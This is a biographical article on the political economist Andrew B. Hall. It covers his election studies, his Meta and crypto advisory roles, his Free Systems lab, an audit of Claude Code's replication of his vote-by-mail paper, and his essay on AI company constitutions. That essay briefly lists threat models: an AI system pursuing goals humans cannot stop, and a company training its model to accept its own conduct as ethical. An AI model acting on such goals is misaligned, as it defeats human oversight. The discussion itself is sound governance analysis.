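# Andrew B. Hall: career and work on elections, online platforms and AI governance

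## Education, appointments and outside roles

Andrew B. Hall is an American political economist at Stanford University. He holds the Davies Family chair at the Graduate School of Business (GSB) and is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, Stanford's public policy research centre. He built his academic reputation on statistical studies of American elections, then spent years advising technology companies on governance. Since late 2025 he has run Free Systems, a lab that studies AI and democracy and publishes a newsletter of the same name. In autumn 2026 he appears to have gone on leave from Stanford to work at the AI company Anthropic.

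People who follow AI governance read Hall partly because AI companies have used his work. According to the Hoover Institution, he built the first systematic evaluation of whether leading AI models resist authoritarian requests, and Anthropic used it to train and evaluate its model Opus 4.8. An evaluation is a fixed set of test requests that researchers use to measure how AI models behave. Hall is a Hoover fellow, and the description of his evaluation as the first is Hoover's own. Having a developer use his test in training gives him more direct influence than most scholars of politics have.

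In Stanford GSB's 2024 profile *Andrew B. Hall*, the University of Chicago professor Ethan Bueno de Mesquita said that most people in tech who think about decentralised decision-making come to it as engineers, while Hall treats it as a problem of political institutions and human behaviour. Bueno de Mesquita is a sympathetic source, having written with Hall about online platforms, but Hall had been publishing on elections and legislatures for about a decade before his first study of language models, in 2025.

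Andrew B. Hall is easy to confuse with Robert E. Hall, another Hoover economist, and web searches for "Hall" and "Hoover" return results about both men. Stanford Report's *Robert E. Hall wins Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences* (2026) is about the latter, an emeritus professor who built models of economic volatility.

### From classics to political economy

Hall received his BA in economics and classics from Stanford in 2009. He started with classics and added economics because he worried about finding a job, but he had no clear plan as graduation approached. According to Stanford GSB, he found his direction the summer after his junior year, when he dropped a planned consulting internship to work as a research assistant to Stephen Haber, a Stanford professor of political science, history and economics.

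Through Haber he discovered political economy, the study of political institutions with the data and methods of economics. Hall places the field "halfway between political science and economics". It appealed to him because he could take the questions he knew from ancient authors, about how to design a government that works, and try to answer them with the tools from his economics classes. He still describes his work for technology companies in those terms, as designing constitutions and democracies for online platforms.

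Hall earned his doctorate at Harvard. His entry in the alumni records of Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science lists him as a PhD student from August 2011 to May 2015 in the Department of Government, which is Harvard's name for its political science department. His CV lists a PhD in political science and a master's in statistics.

Hall's statistics degree is relevant to his later election research, much of which uses natural experiments, in which real events split similar cases into treated and untreated groups almost at random. Very close elections are the standard example in his field, and as a graduate student he co-wrote a paper that tested the method on more than 40,000 of them. His CV lists eleven peer-reviewed articles dated 2014 or 2015, including a study of extremist candidates in primaries that drew wide attention the year he graduated.

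### Posts at Stanford

Hall returned to Stanford as an assistant professor in July 2015 and was a full professor four years later. The dates below come from his October 2024 CV, except for the first Hoover fellowship, which appears in *Andrew Hall*, his page at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| July 2015 to August 2018 | Assistant professor of political science |
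| September 2018 to September 2019 | Associate professor of political science |
| January 2019 onwards | Senior fellow, Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research |
| September 2019 to September 2024 | Professor of political science |
| July 2022 onwards | Professor of political economy, Graduate School of Business |
| Academic year 2022–23 | Senior fellow by courtesy, Hoover Institution |
| May 2023 onwards | Davies Family Professor of Political Economy, Graduate School of Business |
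| September 2024 onwards | Senior fellow, Hoover Institution |

One of Hall's two Hoover appointments was a courtesy appointment, a secondary title for someone whose main post is elsewhere in the university. SIEPR lists it for a single academic year. The other is a regular senior fellowship that began in September 2024. According to his Stanford University directory page, *Andrew Hall*, his professorship in the political science department ended that same month, and he has since held a courtesy title in the department. Over two years, his base moved from a social science department to a business school and a policy institute, both of which now house his lab.

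His teaching also changed. In 2022–23 he taught Blockchain Governance, which the computer science department, the business school and the law school all offered. (A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central owner.) The next year he taught a course on building trustworthy products in a divided world. By 2025–26 his courses included AI and Power: Five Big Questions, and one named after Free Systems. He also taught Political Economy I in 2023–24 and 2025–26. He has been an associate editor of the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* since June 2019, and his Stanford GSB faculty page lists a Spence Faculty Fellowship for 2023–24.

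His work at the Hoover Institution now centres on AI. On 1 May 2026 he opened "Designing Liberty in an Algorithmic Age", an invitation-only conference Hoover held on how societies can govern powerful AI and keep human agency. He is also the contact for a Hoover team, described in the institution's *Human Empowerment in the Age of AI*, that aims to write a research agenda for keeping humans in control of AI.

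### Advisory roles and what he discloses

Hall has advised companies for nearly as long as he has been a professor. His longest advisory role, with Facebook (now Meta), began in December 2017, according to his CV. The role arose because the company's senior leaders wanted to know, after the 2016 presidential election, whether and how the platform had affected democracy. He began with narrow questions, such as whether Facebook should allow political advertisements and whether anyone should fact-check them, and gradually moved to the broader question of how users might share in such decisions.

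It is less clear when his role at Meta ended. Hoover's biography of him, as of September 2026, describes the role as past and lasting eight years, first on governance and strategy in global affairs and later in the Wearables Business Group, the division for devices such as smart glasses. Eight years from December 2017 runs to about the end of 2025, which is consistent with a16z crypto's *Andrew Hall*, which still listed him as advising the wearables group in December 2025. His GSB faculty page listed Meta as a current role as late as June 2026, but that page looks out of date.

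Hall has been a research adviser at a16z crypto, the arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that invests in blockchain companies, since October 2022. He works with its research group on how organisations without a central owner make decisions. He became an affiliate of the Center for Blockchain Research in April 2022. The Hoover Institution lists the a16z role as current, along with a newer role advising the company Forum AI on AI governance.

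These names are probably not the full list. On his personal website, Hall writes that he advises "tech companies, startups, blockchain protocols, and others", without naming them. His biographies there and at Stanford, Hoover and a16z crypto do not include what any of the roles pay. He has disclosed at least one tie in his newsletter, Free Systems. When he recommended a book there in mid-2026 by Chris Dixon, who leads a16z crypto, he told readers in the same sentence that he is an adviser at Dixon's fund, but he did not say how much money is involved.

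Hall's outside roles are less of a concern for his election papers, which have little to do with Meta or crypto. He posts replication materials for most of these papers, so other researchers can rerun the analysis. His writing on how platforms and crypto organisations should govern themselves raises more concern, because there he recommends designs to industries that have engaged him. This doesn't show that his advisory work biased his research, but it is a reason to put more weight on the studies with open data than on the essays.

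### Free Systems

In the spring of 2024 Hall told Stanford GSB that chatbots and customised advertisements would probably have minimal effect on voters, and that he worried more that the losing side in that year's election would blame language models for its defeat. His later turn to AI does not really contradict this, because it had less to do with persuasion than with what the models could now do and who would control them.

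Hall launched Free Systems in late 2025, prompted by the arrival of capable coding agents. These are AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision by writing and running programs. Hall told Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, that he had tested one on an empirical paper he wrote in 2020. He asked Claude to collect all the data that had accumulated since, rerun the analyses and write the updated paper. Claude made some mistakes but did a good job overall, which surprised him. He took this as a sign that the technology would transform society, so people urgently needed to understand how to govern it. He also saw in it a new way for researchers to work.

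Hoover says the lab studies how to preserve human liberty "in an increasingly algorithmic world". Its members stress-test AI models, run governance pilots and build prototype tools meant to give individuals a say in how companies run AI and online platforms. Hall told Gilson that he wants to find out whether people can use AI to improve democracy, so that they are better able to oversee AI and are not displaced by it.

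The lab publishes on Substack, a newsletter platform, and aims for one new piece of research a week. Hall thinks journals are too slow for this subject because AI companies change their products so rapidly. His study with Janet Malzahn of how election-denying candidates fared in the 2022 midterms, for example, came out in the *American Political Science Review* in October 2024, nearly two years after the vote. That delay does little harm to a finding about voters, but a finding about a particular AI model would by then describe a product that its maker had long since replaced.

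The other reason, Hall told Gilson, is that the lab wants to speak directly to AI companies and governments about what they should be doing, and not only to other academics. He wants both slow and fast research, with AI helping the fast kind meet "some minimal standards of rigor".

That minimal standard is lower than the one a journal's referees apply, and a weekly post reaches readers before any referee has seen it. In place of review, Hall offers openness and quick replies. When the lab released research on political fundraising emails in mid-2026, two outsiders, John Horton and Milan Singh, used coding agents to publish new analyses of the data within an hour. This is a real check, but it works only when someone is interested, and extending a dataset is different from looking for errors in the original. Hall does report his own misses. In January 2026 he predicted that AI would bring a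 flood of papers, many of them poor, to political science, and about six months later he wrote that this did not seem to be happening yet.

In practice, the newsletter has come out a little less than weekly. Reletter's directory entry for *Free Systems*, from late November 2026, lists 36 issues in about a year, or roughly three a month. The contributors are students, research fellows and established academics. Dan Thompson of UCLA, Alexander Fouirnaies of the University of Chicago and Sandy Handan-Nader of New York University all wrote election papers with Hall before they wrote for the lab.

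All the research is free to read. Hall added paid subscriptions to his Substack newsletter in mid-2026 because, he said, Substack takes a cut of subscription income and so promotes newsletters that charge. He promised to keep none of the money and to put it into a community fund for events, student grants and other programmes. He acknowledged that readers had to trust him on this, and planned to move the fund into a crypto wallet so that subscribers could audit its balance and spending.

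### The move to Anthropic

Hall's author biography, as Reletter reproduced it in November 2026, describes him as "MTS @ The Anthropic Institute" (member of technical staff) and as on leave from his professorship at Stanford GSB and Hoover. The biography gives no start date, but Hoover did not mention Anthropic in September, so he probably moved in the autumn. The evidence is a single secondhand line, and the terms of the job are not public.

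The Institute is the part of Anthropic that studies how powerful AI will affect society and reports its findings to the public. Anthropic formed it under co-founder Jack Clark from three existing teams, which test the limits of the company's models, study how people use them and track their effect on the economy. Hall was not among the founding hires Anthropic announced. One of those hires, the economist Anton Korinek, also came on leave from a university chair.

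Hall's job at Anthropic matters more for how to read his work than his Meta or crypto roles do. In June 2026, as an outside critic of the company, he told Gilson that the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which sets out the values they should hold, was not an effective safeguard because the company could change it whenever it wanted. He may well still think so, and at the Institute he would have access to information that only AI developers hold. But when Free Systems, which he founded, now compares Claude with rival models or judges Anthropic's rules, he is being paid by one of the companies under study. The work he published before the autumn of 2026 does not have that particular conflict.

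## Studies of elections from voting records

A recurring problem in Hall's election research is that places that make a political choice differ from places that don't. A district that nominates a far-left or far-right candidate probably has voters who like such candidates, so if the candidate does well in the general election, that doesn't show how a moderate would have done there. The studies that made Hall's reputation use cases in which the choice was close to random.

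### Extremists who barely win

Hall (2015), in *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?*, used close primaries for the US House of Representatives between 1980 and 2010. (In a primary, a party's voters choose its candidate for the general election.) Suppose an extremist beats a moderate with 50.2% of the vote in one district, while in another the extremist loses with 49.8%. Luck could have reversed either result, so across many such races the two groups of districts should be alike in everything except the nominee. If the party then does worse in the first group, the nominee is the reason. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. Hall estimated an equation of this form:

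Y = β₀ + β₁E + f(V) + ε

Y is the party's result in the general election. E is 1 if the extremist won the primary and 0 if the moderate did. V is the extremist's margin in the primary, f(V) is a smooth curve of how results normally change with that margin, and ε is everything else that affects the result. β₁ is the sudden jump in Y as V crosses zero.

Hall estimated each candidate's ideology from the donors to their primary campaign. A candidate whose donors also support the most conservative members of Congress counts as very conservative. Hall included a primary only if the ideological gap between the two leading candidates was at least as wide as in the median contested primary. An "extremist" is therefore the more extreme of two candidates from the same party and does not necessarily hold fringe views.

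When the extremist barely won the primary, the party's share of the general-election vote fell by about 9 to 13 percentage points, and its chance of winning the seat fell by 35 to 54 points. Each range covers estimates from equations with different curves and different definitions of a close race. The penalty was larger than average where no incumbent was running and almost disappeared in districts that were safe for the party. Nominating an extremist backfired on the primary voters who wanted one, because the other party so often won the seat. When Democrats chose the candidate further to the left, the district's next representative voted more conservatively on average, and the reverse happened with Republicans.

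The sample is only 504 primaries, all with two candidates who had raised a fair amount of money. The method also can't separate the effect of ideology from that of other traits that distinguish extremists. Hall found no clear difference between extremists and more moderate candidates in their experience of office or in what they raised for the primary. But political action committees, through which companies and interest groups donate, supplied a much smaller share of extremists' money in the general election, so losing these groups' support may explain part of the penalty.

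### Whose supporters turn out

Such a heavy penalty is puzzling because surveys suggest that many American voters know little about candidates' positions. In *Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?* (2018), Hall and Daniel Thompson, then his doctoral student, argued that few voters need to change sides to produce it. They applied the close-primary method to House races from 2006 to 2014 and measured each party's share of turnout. If 100 Democrats and 200 Republicans vote, the Democratic share is a third.

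Nominating an extremist cut the party's share of turnout by 6 to 10 percentage points. In the version of the equation that tends to give the smallest estimates, turnout share fell by 6 points and vote share by 7, so changes in who voted could account for most of the loss in vote share. Hall and Thompson could not rule out that some voters also switched parties.

They illustrated the idea with a standard assumption in political economy, that a voter's dislike of a candidate grows faster than the distance between them. In an example with a Republican voter at 1 on a left-right scale and a Democratic voter at −1, dislike equals the distance squared. If the Republicans replace a moderate at 0.5 with an extremist at 1, the Republican voter's dislike falls from 0.25 to 0, while the Democratic voter's rises from 2.25 to 4. The extremist displeases Democrats far more than she pleases Republicans,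 so she gives Democrats more reason to vote.

This explanation is less secure than the penalty itself. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025) describes research by Austin Cutler, Hans Hassell and Kevin Reuning, who used surveys of more than 250,000 people. Respondents were more likely to turn out for their own party's candidate when they saw that candidate as more extreme, nearly the opposite of Hall and Thompson's result. Such surveys are weak evidence about causes, since keen partisans may both vote more reliably and see candidates differently. But Hall and Thompson had at most 230 primaries, and when they scored candidates on a scale built to predict votes in Congress, the turnout effect shrank to between 4 and 6 points, with standard errors (a measure of statistical uncertainty) about as large as the estimates.

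### Signs that the penalty has shrunk

For 2006 to 2014, Hall and Thompson still found that an extremist nominee cut the party's chance of winning by 34 to 51 percentage points. Studying House races more generally, Canes-Wrone and Kistner (2022) found in *Out of Step and Still in Congress?* that the penalty declined gradually from 1980 onwards. The decline was consistent for challengers, but for incumbents the result depended on the measure of ideology and the statistical model. By 2010–2016, according to Good Authority, the two researchers could no longer distinguish the overall effect from zero. Their comparison covers a much broader set of races than Hall's, but it is more exposed to the problem he set out to avoid, that extreme candidates tend to run where voters like them.

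Hall's later work also suggests that moderates' electoral advantage has declined. Handan-Nader, Myers and Hall wrote in a February 2022 draft of *Polarization and State Legislative Elections* that moderates' advantage in general elections for state legislatures had "shrunk to nearly zero" over the previous decade. The published version makes a weaker claim. According to Good Authority, it found that ideology mattered half as much in 2020 as in 2000, and that nominating an extremist who barely won the primary reduced the party's vote share by 2 to 5 points. That can decide a close race, but it is well below the 9 to 13 points in the 2015 study. Some of the gap may reflect the difference in office, because voters know less about candidates for state legislatures.

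Evidence on the latest elections comes mostly from newsletters and magazines. Strength In Numbers modeled the 2024 House races and concluded that moderates did a little better on average, but by much less than the normal uncertainty in such races. The Argument's *We checked The NYT’s data. Moderates still win* disagreed, arguing that Democrats win more often with candidates who match their districts. After the 2026 midterms, a left-wing opinion piece in Jacobin, *Did Moderate Democrats Really Outperform the Left?* (2026), called the moderates' advantage minuscule at best.

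The 35-to-54-point figure is therefore best read as an average for 1980 to 2010. A party probably still loses votes by running an extremist in a competitive seat, but the figure is a poor guide to how many.

### *Who Wants to Run?*

General-election voters are hard to blame for the polarisation of Congress if they favoured moderates for most of this period. In a 2015 summary of his research, Hall had already suggested another cause, a change in who runs. He developed the idea in his book *Who Wants to Run?* (2019), where he argues that serving in Congress has become a worse job. As he told Stanford GSB, legislators' pay has become less competitive and party leaders now draft much of the policy. House members are also expected to spend four hours a day or more on fundraising calls. Committed ideologues may accept those terms to keep the other side out of power, but pragmatists with good careers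 elsewhere have less reason to run.

Hall described the book's main test in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *If Moderates Are Electable, Why Are Ideologues Winning?* (2019). He estimated the ideology of everyone who had run for the House, including the losers. He found that the House would have been almost as polarised as it was if every district had always elected the most moderate person on the ballot. On this evidence, voters could have done little to reduce polarisation by choosing differently among the candidates who ran.

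The test doesn't show why the field of candidates changed, though. Pay and fundraising are one explanation. Another is that moderates stay out because they expect to lose the primary, in which case voters are shaping the field before anyone declares. The 2022 draft by Handan-Nader and colleagues gives the second explanation some support, since it reports that extreme candidates' advantage in contested state primaries had doubled in a decade. The test can't distinguish between the two explanations because Hall's fictional voters choose only among people who had already decided to run.

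The political scientist Stephen Utych disputed a different part of the argument in the same Niskanen Center programme. Using House elections from 1980 to 2012, he found that extreme candidates in both parties had become steadily more likely to win and moderates less likely. He accepted that Hall's method was better at showing cause and effect. Hall agreed that the moderates' advantage might have fallen, especially in 2010 and 2012, but said it was still not close to zero. Later research has moved closer to Utych's view. If voters now care little about moderation, better pay and less fundraising might lead more moderates to run for Congress without getting many more of them elected.

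### Mail ballots and party advantage

In June 2020, as states argued over how to hold an election during the pandemic, Thompson, Jennifer Wu, Jesse Yoder and Hall published *Universal vote-by-mail has no impact on partisan turnout or vote share*. Under universal vote-by-mail, election officials mail a ballot to every registered voter. Many people expected it to help Democrats.

California, Utah and Washington had introduced the system county by county, which allowed a comparison called difference-in-differences. Suppose the Democratic share rises from 50% to 54% in counties that switch to mail ballots, and from 48% to 51% in counties in the same state that have not switched yet. The second group's 3-point rise is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the switch is the remaining 1 point. This works only if the share would have changed by the same amount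 in both groups without the switch.

They probably would not have. The simplest version of the comparison, for elections from 1996 to 2018, gives Democrats an extra 2.9 percentage points. But counties that switched had already been drifting towards the Democrats, so the researchers gave each county its own trend over time:

D = βM + county effect + state-and-year effect + county trend + ε

D is the Democratic vote share, and M is 1 once a county has switched and 0 before. The estimated effect β falls to 1.1 points with a linear trend for each county, and to 0.7 points (0.007 as a share of the vote) with a quadratic one. Overall turnout rose by about 2 points.

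The title's claim of "no impact" is too strong, because with a standard error of 0.003, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to a little over one point. Hall told Grossmann (2026), in *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, that the study's imprecision was a weakness. The finding does rule out the large Democratic gain that many people expected.

### Claude's rerun and the audit

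Hall gave this paper to Claude Code to see how much of his own work AI could do, and posted Claude's new version on 3 January 2026. In *The 100x Research Institution*, his account of the experiment, he wrote that the work cost about ten dollars and took under an hour. He then commissioned Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, to extend the study by hand and check Claude's work against the result. Straus had not worked on the project before, but he studies in the department where Thompson teaches.

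Straus and Hall (2026) reported in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* that Claude reproduced the original estimates exactly and that its new estimates were close to Straus's. The table gives the estimates with quadratic trends, where 0.01 is one percentage point and standard errors are in parentheses.

| Version | Elections | Effect on Democratic vote share | Effect on turnout |
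|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 1996–2018 | 0.007 (0.003) | 0.021 (0.008) |
| Claude Code | 1996–2024 | 0.003 (0.003) | 0.021 (0.006) |
| Straus, with Claude's definition of a switch | 1996–2024 | 0.004 (0.003) | 0.017 (0.005) |
| Straus, counting all counties that mail every voter a ballot | 1996–2024 | 0.009 (0.004) | 0.022 (0.008) |

Claude's most important omission was six races for governor or senator in Utah and Washington in 2020 and 2024. Leaving them out made little difference, because every county in those states had switched by then. Claude also got the date wrong for one of 30 California counties, a mistake Straus also made at first. It changed the original definition of turnout, didn't calculate turnout for 2022 although it had the figures, and kept poor records of its decisions.

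Claude's work was much worse where the instructions asked for new analyses. It dropped the county trends that the original conclusion depends on, and it put a jumble of unexplained checks into one table. In another analysis, Straus could not work out exactly what Claude had done, because the paper described a different set of counties from the one used in the code.

The biggest problem was with the question itself. The original study counted a California county as switching when it adopted the state's Voter's Choice Act, which brought in universal vote-by-mail along with other changes. In 2020, however, California ordered counties to mail every voter a ballot because of the pandemic, and it later made this permanent. Claude kept the old definition and did not mention the new law. Hall told Grossmann that most human research assistants would have done the same.

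From 2020 on, Claude was therefore comparing counties under the Act with counties outside it that also mailed everyone a ballot. Such a comparison tends to show little difference even if mail ballots help one party. When Straus counted every California county as having switched by 2020, the estimate rose to 0.009, three times Claude's figure.

That estimate also has a weakness, because the new elections only allow comparisons between counties that have just switched and counties that switched earlier. Utah and Washington had already switched completely, so after 2020 none of the three states had any counties left without universal mail ballots. Hall told Grossmann that the extra data made the estimated effect a little smaller and more precise, but this is true only under the old definition. The difference between 0.003 and 0.009 is within the margin of error, and the three additional election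 years added very little evidence on whether mail ballots help Democrats.

This was close to a best-case test of AI, because Claude had the original code, well-organized public data and a detailed plan that Hall had drawn up with Claude's help. The test dates from January 2026, and newer models are considerably more capable. Even so, most of the audit's value came from someone who knew the subject well enough to notice that a change in the law had made the comparison invalid. Hall expects some researchers to have AI run many versions of a study and report only the results that look significant. He wants every new empirical paper to come with proof that an AI agent has reproduced its results. In this case, the code would have passed such a check despite the problem with the law.

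### Whether AI can sway voters

In 2024, Hall predicted that chatbots and tailored advertisements would hardly influence voters. He based this prediction on what he called "the stubbornness of the American voter" and did not cite any experiments on AI. He also warned that start-ups would boast about AI products for influencing voters and that journalists would believe them. He thought such stories could do harm even if they were false, because democratic systems are strong only while most voters believe they are hard to subvert.

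Older research on campaigns gives his view some support. In their 2018 paper, Hall and Thompson cited evidence that a single get-out-the-vote effort changes turnout by only about one percentage point on average, but they also cited an estimate of about eight points for a presidential campaign's combined efforts. If AI makes such contacts cheap enough to repeat on a large scale, their small effects could add up. Both figures measure turnout in campaigns run by people, so they are weak evidence about whether a chatbot can change which candidate someone supports.

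## Rules for platforms, crypto organisations and AI companies

In his election papers, Hall mostly asked questions that data could settle. After 2016, Facebook brought him questions that depended partly on what people value, such as whether to allow or fact-check political advertisements. Hall came to think that a company shouldn't decide these alone, and told Stanford GSB that "they looked more to me like decisions the public should help to make."

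Facebook had already tried letting users vote, as Kiger (2023) recounts in *Inside a Government Where People Are Paid to Vote*. In 2009, after a backlash against new community standards, the company offered to work with its critics on an alternative and let users choose between the two. Hardly anyone voted, and Facebook's version won. In a second vote in 2012, roughly 340,000 of more than 900 million users took part, or 0.038%.

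Hall thinks few people take part because they open Facebook to see what their friends are doing, not to work through a hard policy question. He also warns that low participation online often lets political extremists take over, because they are willing to do the tedious work of moderating forums. In his book on Congress, he similarly argues that serving there is an unattractive job that appeals mainly to committed ideologues.

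### Oversight at Meta

In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay about AI companies, Hall wrote that at Meta he had helped to design "both crowdsourced and expert-driven oversight for content moderation", but he didn't name the schemes. The expert-driven one is probably the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions to keep or remove posts. Hall presents it as a model later in the essay, and SIEPR's older biography of him lists appeals processes among the systems he works on. The crowdsourced one may be Community Notes, which lets users add context to one another's posts. It is unclear how much Hall contributed to either, so how well they have worked is better evidence about this type of scheme than about him.

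The Oversight Board has reviewed more than 200 cases since 2020, according to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026). Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but only has to respond to its policy recommendations. It had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The law review article *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that the Board has consistently avoided the hardest and most controversial questions, which Meta set it up to answer.

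The Board also depends on Meta for money. In April 2026 Tech Brew relayed a report that Meta had told members it might stop paying after 2028. The next month the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had secured the Board's operations through 2028. The money goes into a trust, and Meta can't take it back. But the announcement included no commitment beyond 2028, and Quartz (2026) reported that Meta had not yet transferred all of the funds for 2028.

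Community Notes has a weaker record so far. Meta dropped its American fact-checking programme in favour of it in January 2025, and in the first six months users produced only 900 published notes in the United States. Over the same period, professional fact-checkers labelled about 35 million posts in the European Union. The gap is large, even though one figure counts notes and the other counts labelled posts. Outsiders can't judge much more because Meta has released so little information. DiResta and Mantzarlis (2025) complained in a comment to the Oversight Board that the company had published no meaningful data on the American pilot.

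They were commenting on Meta's request for the Oversight Board's advice on which countries to leave out when it took Community Notes abroad. Meta chose the question and told the Board not to consider the product's general design or its algorithm. The Board answered independently in March 2026. It warned of human rights risks in repressive states, in some elections and in conflicts, and nevertheless said these risks depended greatly on the product's design. In its *Community Notes PAO* (2026), Meta said it would implement the Board's first recommendation "in part".

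Hall remains hopeful about crowdsourcing. In an interview with Chris Herhalt for the Hoover Institution, he said that news from ordinary users would work only with a new way to judge which sources to trust. He suggested cameras that attach a cryptographic signature to a picture, to prove when and on what device someone took it, along with a marketplace that rewards people for building a reputation for accuracy. Harvard University Press is to publish his book on adapting democracy to online platforms, *A Constitution in the Sky*.

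### Votes for producers

In an essay for *Harvard Business Review*, Hall and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita proposed that companies such as Amazon, Meta and Apple give "governance tokens" to the producers their platforms depend on, such as retailers, designers and content creators. Each token would carry the right to vote on major decisions.

This partly solves the turnout problem. Someone whose shop sells through Amazon depends on Amazon's rules, and so has much more reason to vote than someone who opens Facebook to look at photographs. But producers' interests can differ from the public's. Sellers might well vote for looser rules on refunds, and shoppers would have no say.

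Hall told Kiger that AI companies could try a token scheme safely if they put only "societally consequential decisions that aren't core to the business" to a vote. A shopping site may have plenty of those, but at an AI company the decisions that matter most to society, such as when to release a powerful model, are usually core to the business too.

### Rewards for taking part

Hall found real votes to study in crypto. Many blockchain projects hand their decisions to a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, an online body whose members vote on its rules and money through a blockchain. Members usually have one vote for each digital token they own. a16z crypto's *The web3 governance lab*, which Hall wrote with Eliza Oak, a doctoral student at Yale, explains that DAOs attract researchers because they write their rules in code, can change them often, and let anyone see every vote.

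Hall and Oak studied Optimism, a start-up that makes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain faster and cheaper. Its token holders can vote directly or delegate their votes to a representative. On 9 February 2023 Optimism gave away 11.7 million tokens, worth about $28 million, to more than 300,000 blockchain addresses. It sent 6.8 million of them to 57,204 addresses that had delegated their votes, an average of about $285 per address. The rest went to addresses that had spent enough on transaction fees or met other conditions.

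In *Did OP Airdrop 2 Increase Governance Engagement?*, Hall and Oak used the airdrop as a natural experiment on about 1.2 million addresses, because users knew that a reward was coming but not when or for what. The most engaged participants got the biggest rewards, so Hall and Oak compared addresses with similar delegation records, whose rewards differed mainly because of fees and bonuses. If two users had delegated equally before February but one got more tokens for having paid more in fees, a later difference in their engagement might be due to the reward.

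They found that new delegations jumped after the announcement, including from people who had never delegated. Addresses that received larger rewards later delegated and voted more, and the effect on delegation was greater for small holders. The result for voting is more persuasive, because Optimism had not paid anyone to vote, whereas someone who has just received more tokens automatically has more to delegate. But people who pay more in fees use Optimism more, and they might have become more involved in running it without any reward.

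Hall and Oak were unsure whether the scheme was worth its cost, and whether people would start delegating mindlessly to collect the next payment. *Did OP Airdrop 5 Increase User Retention Rates?*, a later study of a different Optimism giveaway, gives some reason for doubt. The giveaway's effect on whether people kept using the network shrank markedly between 30 and 60 days, though the study did not measure voting.

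Optimism is also one of a16z's portfolio companies. Hall was an adviser to a16z crypto, so he had a conflict of interest when he presented Optimism's scheme as a model for other projects. Oak had been an intern at a16z crypto. The blockchain data are public, so others can check the numbers.

### Liquid democracy

Hall's second large DAO study, *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, written with Sho Miyazaki, examines delegation. Under liquid democracy, members can vote on each issue or hand their vote to anyone they trust. The study covers 18 DAOs from the start of 2021 to the end of 2023, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals.

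Members delegated only about 17% of voting power, and the average delegate voted on 33% of proposals. People who already voted often were more likely to delegate, so the system drew in few inactive members. These figures are probably higher than is typical of DAOs, since Hall and Miyazaki chose DAOs that had kept up regular votes.

Delegates who voted more often attracted more tokens, which suggests that members were not choosing at random. When a DAO built a website where members could find and compare delegates, delegation and voting both rose substantially. Hall and Miyazaki estimated these increases with the same difference-in-differences method as the vote-by-mail study. Hall recommends such websites, along with rewards for delegates who participate. He advises against listing the most popular delegates first, because votes are already concentrated among a few of them.

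None of this shows that delegation leads to better decisions. The Living Library's *Liquid Democracy Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* summarises two experiments, one designed for the laboratory and one online, in which groups did worse with liquid democracy than when everyone voted or when people could abstain. Participants delegated more than the researchers expected, whereas DAO members delegated little. Hall's data measure participation, not the quality of members' decisions, so they can't settle whether more delegation would help a DAO.

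### From token holders to citizens

Token holders differ from citizens in ways that matter for all these results. They can buy more votes, or sell their tokens and leave. One person can control several addresses, so 1.2 million addresses may belong to far fewer people. Large holders can also dominate the voting. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* (2026), a study in *Management Science* that combines a theoretical model with voting data, found that platforms grow less when ownership is concentrated.

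Hall cautiously sees a possible lesson in this. He told Kiger that earlier research suggests paying people to vote would do little for turnout, but that a series of rewards giving them a stake in the country, such as shares in an index fund, might do more. In support, he cited his own finding that people vote more in local elections after buying a house. However, Optimism users could sell their tokens the same day they received them, whereas buying a house ties people to a town for years.

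The discouraging findings probably apply to social networks and chatbots better than the encouraging ones do. DAO members have money at stake and can vote from a computer, yet most still leave voting to someone else or don't vote at all. Users of a social network or a chatbot have less reason to take part.

### "The Enlightened Absolutists"

Unlike Facebook's user votes, a DAO's votes can take effect automatically through code, so the founders can't quietly ignore a proposal that members pass. Hall had this in mind when he turned to AI companies in January 2026, a week after Anthropic published a revised constitution for Claude.

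In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Hall argues that Anthropic's constitution for Claude isn't really a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it whenever it likes. He accepts that the company has thought seriously about abuse of power. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate control. But Anthropic also trains Claude, and could train it to believe that whatever Anthropic does is ethical. Hall makes the same criticism of OpenAI's Model Spec and Google's AI Principles, though he gives OpenAI credit for not using the word "constitution".

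Hall distinguishes three dictatorships that people fear from AI. A company could become too powerful for anyone to regulate, a government could use AI to make opposition impossible, or an AI system could pursue goals of its own that humans can't stop. He thinks the remedy in each case begins with old ideas about limiting power:

- **Divided power.** The Greek historian Polybius credited Rome's stability to consuls, senate and assemblies that could each block the others.
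- **Rules that enforce themselves.** After 1688 the English Crown needed Parliament's consent for taxes and loans. A king who broke the bargain stood to lose his money and perhaps his throne, so it paid him to keep it.
- **Permanence.** Frederick the Great of Prussia was tolerant and well read, but nothing bound his successors to govern as he had. Hall asks what would happen to Anthropic's values after a stock market listing or a change of leader.

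As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven people whose only job is to prevent these dictatorships. A contract would guarantee it access to Anthropic's safety tests, release decisions and internal deliberations. The board could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. If Anthropic would not accept that, the board should at least be able to warn the public. A full constitution would go further, because the company couldn't amend it alone or dismiss the outsiders who enforce it.

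Hall responds to the objection that a company that binds itself will lose to less careful rivals. He says Anthropic could promise to accept outside reviewers with the authority to halt its work, on the condition that OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept the same. He compares this to arms control.

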